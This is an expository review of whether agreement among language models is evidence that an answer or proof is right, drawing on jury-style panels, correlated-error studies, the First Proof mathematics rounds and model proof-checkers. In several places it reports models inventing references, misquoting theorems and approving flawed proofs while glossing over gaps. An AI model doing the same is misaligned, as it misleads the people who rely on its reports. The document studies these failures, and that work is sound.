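*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) combines accuracy, error correlation and shared wrong answers in one mathematical model and compares it with the behaviour of real panels. In the model, each problem's difficulty sets the chance that a given panel member solves it. This chance averages *a* across problems, and the more it varies between them, the higher the error correlation *ρ*. A member that fails gives one particular shared wrong answer with probability *s*, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other member gives. Two failing members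 therefore give the same wrong answer with probability *s*², which replaces *c*.

The chance that all *M* members agree on a wrong answer is

*s*ᴹ × [(1 − *a*)*k* / *k*] × [((1 − *a*)*k* + 1) / (*k* + 1)] × … × [((1 − *a*)*k* + *M* − 1) / (*k* + *M* − 1)]

where *k* = 1/*ρ* − 1. Take four members with *a* = 0.6, *ρ* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, so that *k* = 1. The fractions are then 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85. Each is the chance that one more member fails when all the earlier ones have failed, and they rise because every failure is a sign that the problem is hard. The first two multiply to 28%, as in the calculation for two models, and all four multiply to 19%. The chance that four failing members all give the shared answer is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16. The panel is therefore unanimously wrong on about 1.2% of problems.

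A similar product gives a 37% chance that all four members are right, so a unanimous answer from four would be right about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for two. On yes-or-no questions, where *s* is 1, going from two members to four raises the chance that a unanimous answer is right only from 63% to 66%.

Liu's main panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each from a different company. Liu tested them on seven benchmarks: two years of AIME, two other sets of competition problems (MATH-500 and OlympiadBench), school arithmetic (GSM8K), graduate science (GPQA) and general knowledge with ten options per question (MMLU-Pro).

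To compare the panel with repeated sampling of one model, Liu had Qwen write twelve solutions to each problem. One method chose Qwen's most common answer. The other chose the answer with the most support from panel members, who had solved the problem without seeing Qwen's solutions. The table gives the accuracy of both methods. Its last two columns show how often the four members agreed when each answered once.

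| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen's most common answer | Panel's choice | All four agreed | All four agreed and were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 85.0% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 53.4% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 1.4% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 13.1% | 3.0% |
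| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.0% | 14.3% |

The panel's choice was better on every benchmark, though the difference on GPQA could easily be chance. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is six problems, and no method of choosing could have done better, because Qwen's solutions to the other problems were all wrong. Even with 32 samples, Qwen's most common answer was right on 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the four panel members, answering once each, reached 70.0%.

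Liu attributes the gain to less correlated errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between three Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different companies. But some of the gain came from adding stronger models. Removing Claude or Kimi from the panel lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 70% to 50%, while removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. To hold average accuracy equal, Liu also compared mixed panels with panels made of repeated runs of each member. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, but hardly any higher on AIME 2025 or GPQA.

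The rates of unanimous error are more directly relevant to reproductions. Liu describes them as near zero on competition mathematics, but the panel gave only 16 unanimous answers on AIME, ten from one year and six from the other. All 16 were correct, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 21%, by the same 95% interval as for repeated runs. OlympiadBench is also competition mathematics, and the panel was unanimously wrong there more often than on GPQA. On OlympiadBench, 7.5% of its unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 30% on MMLU-Pro.

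Liu's formula underestimated the rate of unanimous errors on OlympiadBench. With a single shared wrong answer, it predicted such errors on 0.5% of the problems there and 41% of those in MMLU-Pro. Liu then allowed for several common wrong answers, which changed the predictions to 2.2% and 15.5%, against actual rates of 4.0% and 14.3%. Across the seven benchmarks, the revised predictions missed by an average of 0.9 percentage points. That is a good fit, but Liu had measured *a*, *ρ* and the pattern of wrong answers on problems with known solutions, mostly the same problems later used to test the formula.

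Liu also examined the six unanimous errors on GPQA. Two were correct answers that the grading program failed to recognise, which lowers the rate from 3.0% to 2.0%. The other four came from a convention or assumption that all the models shared. In one, every model gave an energy per mole where the official answer was the same energy per gram. In another, about a particle accelerator, all four models set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Grading problems may also explain some of the 27 unanimous errors on OlympiadBench.

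### How far this carries to open problems

For an open problem, nobody can measure *a* by marking the answers or infer it from how often models agree. Two independent models that are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), and so do two that are each right on only 40%. But their agreed answers are right in 69% of cases in the first pair and 31% in the second. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that the same pattern of agreement is compatible with a wide range of accuracies, in some cases anything from 0% to 100%.

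Asking a model to predict its own success rate is no substitute for measuring it. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems in geometric analysis. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and really were open, so the forecasts implied at least 43 solutions, but the model solved nine.

How much the uncertainty about *a* matters depends on *c*, as the formula for independent errors shows:

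| Share of each model's answers that are right | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 2% | 1% |
| 30% | 95% | 27% | 16% |
| 60% | 99.6% | 82% | 69% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Agreement is strong evidence when models rarely give the same wrong answer, even if they are right only 30% of the time. If they often give the same wrong answer, a reader who doesn't know whether the models are right 30% or 90% of the time learns very little from their agreement.

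The share of a model's answers that are right can be much higher than the share of problems it solves, because it may decline to answer. Liu counted every missing or different answer as a failure to agree, but on an open problem a model can say that it has made only partial progress, as happened on 75 of the 100 problems in geometric analysis. Let *r* be the chance that a model gives a right answer, *w* the chance that it gives a wrong one, and *c* the chance that two wrong answers match. If the models' errors are independent, an agreed answer is right with probability *r*² / (*r*² + *w*²*c*), which excludes problems the models don't answer. Suppose that *c* is 0.5 and each model solves 10% of the problems. If each gives wrong answers to another 2% and doesn't answer the rest, an agreed answer is right 98% of the time, but if each gives wrong answers to all the rest, it is right only 2% of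 the time.

Models differ greatly in how often they withhold an answer. The systems in First Proof's early tests offered proofs for all ten problems, and most of the proofs were wrong. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that three GPT models tried 200 conjectures from recent papers and proposed resolutions for 125. But fresh copies of the same models reviewed those resolutions, so the number of wrong ones is unknown. Withholding answers may also increase *c*, since the mistakes that remain after a model discards its obvious ones are more likely to persuade another model.

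The value of *c* also depends on what the problem asks for. Problems in the seven benchmarks in Liu's main comparison have short final answers, while many open problems ask whether a given statement is true. If most mathematicians expect the statement to be true, models that make mistakes may well produce faulty proofs rather than faulty counterexamples, so their wrong answers would nearly always agree. Two models can also reach the right conclusion through wrong proofs, which would be scored as a success on a benchmark that checks only final answers.

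Agreement on an intricate formula is strong evidence only if the models had to find the formula themselves. Astra and Fable both proved the volume limit in Ehrhart's conjecture, but that formula was given in the question, so their agreement on it counts for no more than a shared "yes". The two teams that worked on unclonable encryption were not given a formula, and their security limits turned out to be two cases of the same one. If the solvers were unrelated, *c* would be tiny and the match would be strong evidence. But both teams used the same model, and two runs of one model are much more likely to share a wrong formula.

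## How often models make the same mistake

The strength of two models' agreement as evidence depends on how often they fail on the same problems and how often their wrong answers match. Researchers have measured both rates on questions with known answers, but nobody can observe them on an open problem. For research mathematics, the best evidence comes from First Proof, whose referees explained how each failed attempt went wrong.

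### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is the probability *c* in the formula for an agreed answer. The paper used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

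| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong options per question | 3 | 9 on most questions |
| Matches expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Average matches between two wrong models | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs that matched more often than random | 97.5% | 100% |

If two models are each right 60% of the time and fail independently, raising *c*, the chance that two wrong answers match, from 13% to 42% lowers the chance that an agreed answer is right from 95% to 84%.

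Some pairs of models almost always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from different companies may therefore share a source of errors.

More accurate models also matched more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy matched about 14 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face questions, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8.

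Better models can match on a larger share of the questions they both miss while sharing fewer mistakes in total. Suppose some questions contain a trap, a wrong option so attractive that two failing models both choose it 90% of the time, while on ordinary questions failing models match a third of the time. Two weak models that both miss 20 ordinary questions and 20 traps will match on 62% of them, or about 25 questions. Two stronger models that both miss 5 ordinary questions and 15 traps will match on 76%, or about 15 questions. Better models may match more often simply because most of the questions they still miss are traps. Errors in the official answers would have a similar effect, because models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong.

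Using a different measure, Goel and colleagues also found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that more capable models made more similar mistakes. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree on many questions just by being right. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are both sure of the same wrong answer count as more alike than two that barely prefer it.

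Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Models weaker than the grader scored too high, because a shared wrong answer counted as correct, and models stronger than the grader scored too low. Estimating a model's success rate on open problems by counting its matches with a second model would produce the same distortion.

### Accepting the same false claim

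If two models both misjudge whether a claim is true, they give the same wrong answer, so how often they make the same mistake depends only on how often they fail on the same claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

The researchers read each model's verdict from its written answer and also with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They built mass-mean and logistic probes, and used both kinds to compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families.

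| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation (mass-mean probes) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement (mass-mean probes) | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation (logistic probes) | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement (logistic probes) | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but it hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim, and with the logistic probes the rate even rose slightly. This is because false agreement also depends on how often each model errs. For example, if two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. If an equally accurate model from another family replaces one of them and the correlation drops to 0.26, false agreement falls to 8.2%. But if the new model accepts 26% of false claims, false agreement is 9.8%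 again, even with the lower correlation.

False agreement between individual pairs of models in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family. The probes had a lower rate of false agreement than the written answers (9.1% against 13.3%) because they made fewer errors, though those errors were at least as correlated as the ones in the written answers.

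Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. The test misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers.

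Mathematicians could use a similar test on an open problem by asking each model for a proof of the conjecture and, separately, for a disproof. A model that confidently supplies both has made a mistake, but the test would miss a model that consistently gives an argument only for the wrong answer.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out shared errors among the claims that two models accept. Given one shared error and one true claim, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on datasets it had not seen. Guessing would give 50%. Research mathematics would be unfamiliar data for the detector, and a much harder test than these short claims, because a proof can go wrong at any of hundreds of steps.

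The error correlations between families in this study, 0.26 and 0.35, are lower than the 0.39 among Kohli's nine judges and the 0.47 that Liu found between models from different companies. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. Two unrelated models have highly correlated errors on a set that mixes trivial and impossible questions, because both get the trivial ones right and the impossible ones wrong. A correlation measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the correlation on another, let alone on open problems.

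### Why competition mathematics looks safer

Liu's panel of four models never agreed on a wrong answer in the AIME school competition. This result differs from the match rates of 42% and 60% largely because the figures measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted matches only among questions that both models got wrong, while Liu counted unanimous errors among all problems. If two models fail on the same 30% of questions and match on 42% of those, they share a wrong answer on about 13% of all questions. Liu also required four models to agree instead of two. In Liu's mathematical model, a 60% match rate between two failing models falls to 36% for four.

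The answer format explains most of what is left. An AIME answer can be any of 1,000 whole numbers, so wrong answers can vary widely, whereas a Helm question has only three wrong options, at least one of which is usually plausible. This fits Ding's finding that agreement between runs was a better guide to correctness on AIME than on four-option science questions. But an open answer format does not always prevent shared mistakes. Liu's panel was unanimously wrong on 4% of the OlympiadBench problems, most of which also ask for a number or formula.

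Subject and difficulty also affect how often models make the same mistake. Science questions often depend on a convention or an unstated assumption, which every model may supply in the same way, while competition problems are usually self-contained. AIME was also hard for this panel, which agreed on only 16 of the 60 problems. On most of the others, at least one model gave a different answer, so the errors showed up as disagreement. The choice of models probably matters less. The leaderboards include many closely related models, but in the regression, coming from the same company raised the match rate by only 2 to 7 points.

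Gorbett and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Chen, say that problems every model fails limit the gain from voting or from sending each question to the model best suited to it. When all models fail the same 30% of problems, even a perfect judge, who picks a right answer whenever there is one, can score at most 70%.

### How First Proof ran its tests

A benchmark of published questions cannot show how often models make the same mistake in research, because they may have seen the answers. The mathematicians behind First Proof therefore collected problems that they or their colleagues had solved in their research but had not yet posted online. For the first round, in February 2026, they encrypted the answers and put them on a public website before anyone submitted a solution (*First Proof*, 2026). Anyone then had a week to try the ten problems.

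A nearly identical proof of the ninth problem already existed, and an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of a proof of the first, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. In the organisers' own tests, the models solved the ninth and tenth problems but failed on the first despite the sketch.

Nobody formally graded the first round. Mathematicians discussed the submissions on a message board, but some were almost impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much a person had helped. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, puts the number of problems solved across all submissions at six or more of the ten. OpenAI's entry came from an internal model that worked with "expert feedback". The round is therefore weak evidence of which problems were beyond every model working alone.

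The second round, in June, had much tighter controls (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project and not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that keeps no data. The organisers ran every system themselves on fresh machines, with a 24-hour limit and no human input. Referees saw each solution under an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and did not know which system had written it.

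A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a specialist to make the correction without checking it afterwards.

| | Field | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
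| 3 | Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Random differential equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6 | Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8 | Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
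| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |

No system solved problems 4, 8 or 10, so choosing the best answer to each problem would have given seven passes, one more than ProofCouncil, the ETH Zurich team's harness, achieved alone. ProofCouncil failed problem 4, the hardest, despite spending $951 on it, more than any system spent on any other problem.

Of the four attempts, ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both used GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model, and the ChatGPT entry was that same model with a single prompt, so these three are not independent. UCLA and ChatGPT passed the same five problems. If each had passed five at random, the chance of a match would be 1 in 252. ProofCouncil passed four of the same five and submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service.

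Only Momus, from Princeton, relied on another company's model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a technical fault corrupted part of its run. The round therefore provides much evidence about how one model's failures persist across harnesses, but very little about how often different companies' models fail together.

The organisers also tried the problems beforehand on several models, including weaker versions of ChatGPT, and none solved any of the ten. They dropped two candidates at this stage because the answers followed quickly from published work. The final set therefore has somewhat fewer easy problems than mathematicians meet in practice, so it may overstate how often models fail together.

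### Failing on the same problem in different ways

If several systems fail on a problem because they all rely on the same false statement, their agreement will mislead people. If they fail in different ways, or report that they are stuck, a reader who compares their answers has a good chance of noticing the failure. The editors' summaries of the referee reports show both patterns, though differing failures were more common.

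Problem 4 is the clearest case of models failing in different ways. The task is to prove certain limits on the sizes of two four-dimensional boxes when one can be mapped onto the other without increasing the area of any surface.

- ProofCouncil made real progress, reduced the problem to a complicated inequality and said plainly that it had not proved the result.
- The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts.
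- ChatGPT quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem.
- Momus stated two false inequalities on its first page. If both boxes grow by a factor *c*, one side of each inequality grows by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so neither can hold at every size.

The failures also differed on problem 10, which was to prove that certain algebras have a property called proper proximality. ProofCouncil had a sound approach but left technical gaps, and the UCLA harness did not address the problem. ChatGPT cited a paper for the main technical result without showing how to apply it. Momus invented a definition of the property and cited a paper older than the general concept to support it.

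Problem 8 is harder to classify. It asks whether a symmetry that reverses the order of one collection of objects extends to a larger collection. The answer is yes, but Momus tried to prove it was no. The problem's authors had predicted that the hardest part would be verifying that the extended map works. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both justified a critical step with references that did not support it, and the UCLA harness left major gaps in two lemmas. The editors' summaries do not show whether ProofCouncil and ChatGPT were missing the same fact.

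The ETH Zurich team later examined the three unsolved problems. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes team member Johannes Schmitt, who said that in some cases the systems seemed to be "missing one more critical and unexpected idea". In others, they had the right plan but could not complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from anything already published. Both explanations suggest that the models lacked the same ideas, which would make them fail on the same problems but is no reason to expect them to agree on a false proof.

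The models came closest to sharing a false step on problem 3, which ProofCouncil passed. In this problem, coins that each show heads with probability *p* are given weights that add up to 1. The task is to find every *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least its average, *p*, with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. This condition fails for *p* = 0.4, for example. With three equal weights, at least two coins must show heads for the total to reach 0.4, which happens only 35.2% of the time.

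The UCLA harness and ChatGPT both argued that the inequality holds for every *p* up to 1/3, and both relied on similar pairs of lemmas. One lemma compares an arbitrary choice of weights with equal weights, and the other estimates how often equally weighted coins reach their average. Both systems presented the lemmas as known results, but the papers they cited do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to the UCLA version of the comparison lemma. They noted that a slightly weaker version of ChatGPT's would be a form of an open conjecture. The summaries do not quote the lemmas exactly, so the two false steps may not be identical.

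The agreed conclusion may be true. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who posed the problem, consider it plausible that the inequality holds up to 1/3, though they can prove it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A reader who compared only the final answers would have seen two systems agree on a plausible range, with no sign that both proofs were invalid. The other two submissions would have helped somewhat. Momus conjectured that the inequality holds only for 0 and fractions of the form 1/*k*, which contradicts the agreed range. ProofCouncil refuted that conjecture by proving the inequality for values such as 2/7, and passed with this partial answer.

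### What later systems solved

A shared failure can be short-lived. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that retried the June problems in September with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and no web access. It produced complete proofs for nine of the ten, including all three that no system had solved in June, and a partial result for problem 3.

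These successes are less certain than the June grades because a model, not an expert, accepted the proofs. The human solutions had also been public for three months, and an operator intervened before the harness solved problem 4. If the proofs are right, the June failures came from limits of one generation of models rather than a lasting weakness.

Together, the systems in the third round, in October, solved all ten new problems, but First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows how little variety there was among them. GPT-6 Astra entered on its own and also served as a base model for two harnesses, ProofCouncil and MerLean. Astra solved seven problems and ProofCouncil nine, while MerLean solved four, according to Jiang and colleagues. A shared base model evidently does not determine the score, since a harness can lower it as well as raise it.

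Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three problems and declined to answer five. The penalty for wrong answers encouraged declining. Declining limits shared errors in a way that a higher success rate does not, because a system that submits no answer cannot appear to confirm another system's mistake.

### Where shared mistakes come from

The most visible cause of mistakes in First Proof's records is that models misstate the theorems they cite. In the June round, referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented references in at least 12 of the 39 submissions. At least six of these were from ChatGPT, while the two harnesses built on the same model had two each. This suggests that a harness can remove some of these mistakes.

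In one misquotation on problem 5, subtle enough to fool a non-specialist, ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the hard part of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues describe a broader pattern behind such errors, in which the systems gave meticulous detail on routine steps and too little on the hardest ones, sometimes citing a reference that did not support the claim. Two models with this pattern are likely to have gaps at the same place in a proof, because the same step will tend to be hard for both.

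Models can also take an argument from the same paper. On problem 2, which concerns a variant of the paper Möbius band, all three systems based on GPT-5.5 Pro adapted a proof that Richard Schwartz published in 2025. Two of them kept even his labels T, B, D and H without citing him. Schwartz's argument was sound and all three solutions passed, but a mistake in the part they borrowed could have appeared in all three. But on problem 9, which asked for a way to count certain coefficients, the same systems found three different descriptions, all correct.

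Another cause is a generalisation that seems natural but is false. The comparison lemma on problem 3 may be an example. Equal weights seem likely to be the worst case, since a symmetrical arrangement is the extreme one in many other problems. But people and models are not always misled by the same generalisations. On problem 7, the authors quickly proved that every loop in a certain space shrinks to a point, then spent two or three hours trying to prove the same for spheres before they found a counterexample. All four AI systems, including Momus, also found counterexamples.

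When a problem leaves a convention unstated, models can all make the same wrong assumption, as Liu's whole panel did about the unit of energy. In mathematics, authors disagree about whether zero is a natural number and whether a ring must contain a 1, and a theorem that holds under one convention can fail under another. Models trained on the same textbooks will tend to make the same choice. Stating the definitions in full removes most of this risk.

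One model can also repeat a mistake in several papers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) attributes the withdrawal of three of OpenAI's October manuscripts to a sign error. If all three had the same wrong sign, they shared one mistake, and their agreement was no evidence that the sign was right.

Two people can write separate proofs of a theorem and both miss the same special case. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem in number theory, and in 1942 George Whaples published another proof of it. One form of the theorem states that if a whole number is an *n*th power modulo all but finitely many primes, then it is an *n*th power of a whole number. "Modulo *p*" means that only the remainder after division by *p* counts. In 1948 Shianghao Wang found that the theorem is false.

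Wang's counterexample is that 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime. The equation *x*⁸ = 16 can be rewritten as

(*x*² − 2)(*x*² + 2)((*x* − 1)² + 1)((*x* + 1)² + 1) = 0

The equation *x*⁸ = 16 has a solution modulo a prime *p* whenever 2, −2 or −1 is a square modulo *p*. At least one of them always is, because if neither 2 nor −1 is a square modulo an odd prime, their product −2 must be. But the equation has no whole-number solution, since 1⁸ is 1 and 2⁸ is 256.

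The exceptions occur only for some exponents divisible by 8, so someone who tested the theorem on every power up to the seventh would have found no counterexample. The false theorem remained in the literature for fifteen years, with two published proofs for the last six.

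## Agreement among models that check a proof

Readers of Grunwald's proof missed that his theorem was false, and so did Whaples, who gave a second, also incorrect, proof. With AI, it is easy to confuse a check of a proof with a second proof, because "three models agree" can mean either that the models reached the same result when asked to solve the problem or that they were shown a finished solution and judged it correct.

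Unlike a model that solves the problem from scratch, a model that checks a proof does not have to find every step itself. It only has to return a yes or a no, so any two models that wrongly approve a proof will agree, even if they made different mistakes.

The checker also follows the author's argument in order, so it reaches any gap after a run of sound steps, where the author claims that the next step follows. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every step after a false assertion can still be valid, so the error may not be visible on the surface.

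Suppose a proof shows that a number is divisible by every prime that divides *n*, and concludes that the number is divisible by *n*. This works when *n* is 30 but can fail when *n* is 12, since 6 is divisible by both 2 and 3 but not by 12. A dozen readers may all miss the error because the sentence reads smoothly in a page of routine algebra.

A model can find an error in a proof that it could not have written. No system could prove the theorem in the fourth problem of First Proof's June round, but anyone who enlarges the boxes can see that Momus's two inequalities are false. Checking also examines the proof itself, which solving the problem a second time does not do.

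### How often models misjudge a proof

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, measured how well six models check a proof when given only the problem and the proof. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were frontier models at the time. The other four, two versions of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3.5, were smaller models that anyone can download.

The proofs came from three collections of olympiad-level problems, called IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench. AI models had written the proofs and human experts had graded them. Where the experts gave marks out of seven, Naik and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it had full marks.

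Each model's score was its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. A checker that approves everything scores 50%. Each model also checked every proof three times, and its consistency was the share of proofs for which all three verdicts were the same.

Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models were up to 25 points less consistent than the frontier models. On average, they also accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

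The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. One of the three prompts, which demanded strict, step-by-step grading, made the models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working line by line may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. The number of approvals a proof receives therefore depends partly on the prompt.

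Naik and colleagues also read the explanations that models gave when they wrongly approved a proof, and found two patterns that were widespread across all the models. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B repeated a proof's invalid combination of inequalities and declared it valid. In another, it invented a justification that the proof lacked and approved the proof without mentioning the gap. A stronger model may be better at filling gaps, which improves its mathematics but not necessarily its ability to check proofs.

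### Twelve prompts for one model

To test whether the small models could find the errors, Naik and colleagues took 200 of the proofs, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini marked the error in each flawed proof with the help of a correct solution, and the researchers inspected 15 of these annotations. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then repeatedly rewrote the checking prompts, aiming for a set that would let GPT-OSS-120B find each marked error with at least one prompt.

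The search produced twelve prompts that together found 137 of the 140 errors (135, according to the paper's introduction). The strictest prompt, which tells the model to presume that the proof is wrong, found only 108 by itself. Another asks the model to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs repairing, so the model's tendency to fill gaps helps to find them.

This result is probably inflated, because Claude Code tuned the prompts on the same 140 proofs, and a model judged whether each objection matched the marked error. With the smaller Qwen model, the same prompts found 90 errors.

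The twelve prompts also rejected too many correct proofs to be relied on for a verdict, with some rejecting more than a third. Even if each prompt rejected only a fifth, independently of the others, 93% of correct proofs would receive at least one rejection. An unexplained "incorrect" from one prompt in a large panel is therefore weak evidence too.

To get a usable verdict, Naik and colleagues ran a second search and settled on eight prompts. The panel uses a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve answers are approvals. One specialised prompt has the model list the conditions of every theorem the proof uses and check each one. Another has it write down what the problem asks and what the proof shows, then compare the two.

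On ProofBench, the panel raised the smaller Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. On IMO-GradingBench, a panel of GPT-OSS-120B calls accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. GPT-5.2 alone, with more time to reason, accepted 5% of the flawed proofs.

These error rates would matter more on open problems, where most proposed proofs may be wrong. Suppose a panel rejects 14% of sound proofs and accepts 14% of flawed ones. Given 200 sound proofs and 800 flawed ones, it would accept 172 of the sound proofs and 112 of the flawed ones, so about four in ten of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

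Asking the same question twelve times worked less well than using the varied panel. Suppose a model overlooks a particular error 90% of the time. If a proof passes when at least eight of twelve repeated checks approve it, the flawed proof will pass 99.6% of the time. If the model instead approves a doubtful proof 65% of the time, the proof will pass in 58% of runs, which explains why repetition left the verdicts inconsistent. Putting the varied panel's twelve sets of instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt.

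### Panels of different models

Prompting one model in several different ways still relies on that model's knowledge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) combined three inexpensive models and gave each one the proof to be judged, a correct proof, and a marking scheme. On the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, human graders agreed with 85.5% of the panel's unanimous approvals. About one unanimous approval in seven was therefore wrong, even though the models had a correct proof to compare with, which they would not have for an open problem.

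A majority rule approved 91.2% of the proofs that the human graders had passed, the highest share of any rule, but it wrongly approved more proofs. Unanimity also gave the most consistent results across four repeated runs. Grayzel recommends unanimity when a wrong approval would do serious harm, as with a claimed theorem. On a sample of 200 proofs, two of the three models and the panel as a whole did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the main gain was lower cost.

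*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) had less success with cheap checkers. It tried three, including GPT-OSS-120B, which was also on Grayzel's panel, but abandoned the idea because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards proofs by certain models. Such a bias would be a serious problem when using one model to confirm another's work, because the checker would let through more errors from the models it favours.

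Model judges can also be confidently wrong about a bad proof. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites the QEDBench benchmark, in which some judges gave near-perfect scores to demonstrably false derivations. On graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) found mostly moderate agreement between a model judge and human experts. On one topic, the experts attributed most failures to hallucinated claims, whereas the judge classified the same answers as using the wrong algorithm, probably because it overlooked subtle errors in the definitions. An expert and a model may therefore both reject a proof but disagree about what is wrong with it.

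Judges can agree much more when their task is easier. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test, BrokenArXiv, that alters true statements from recent papers to make them false and asks models to prove them. Three alternative judges each agreed with the original judge on at least 96.9% of responses. But any claimed proof in this test has to be wrong, so the judges only had to tell whether the model claimed to have one, without finding the error.

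### A reversed condition in OpenAI's sixth chapter

A case from August 2026 shows that checking a proof can reveal things that solving the problem again cannot. Chapter 6 of OpenAI's document on its ten Astra results proves the theorem on quantum parallel repetition, in which two players who share entangled particles but cannot communicate try to win *n* copies of a game at once.

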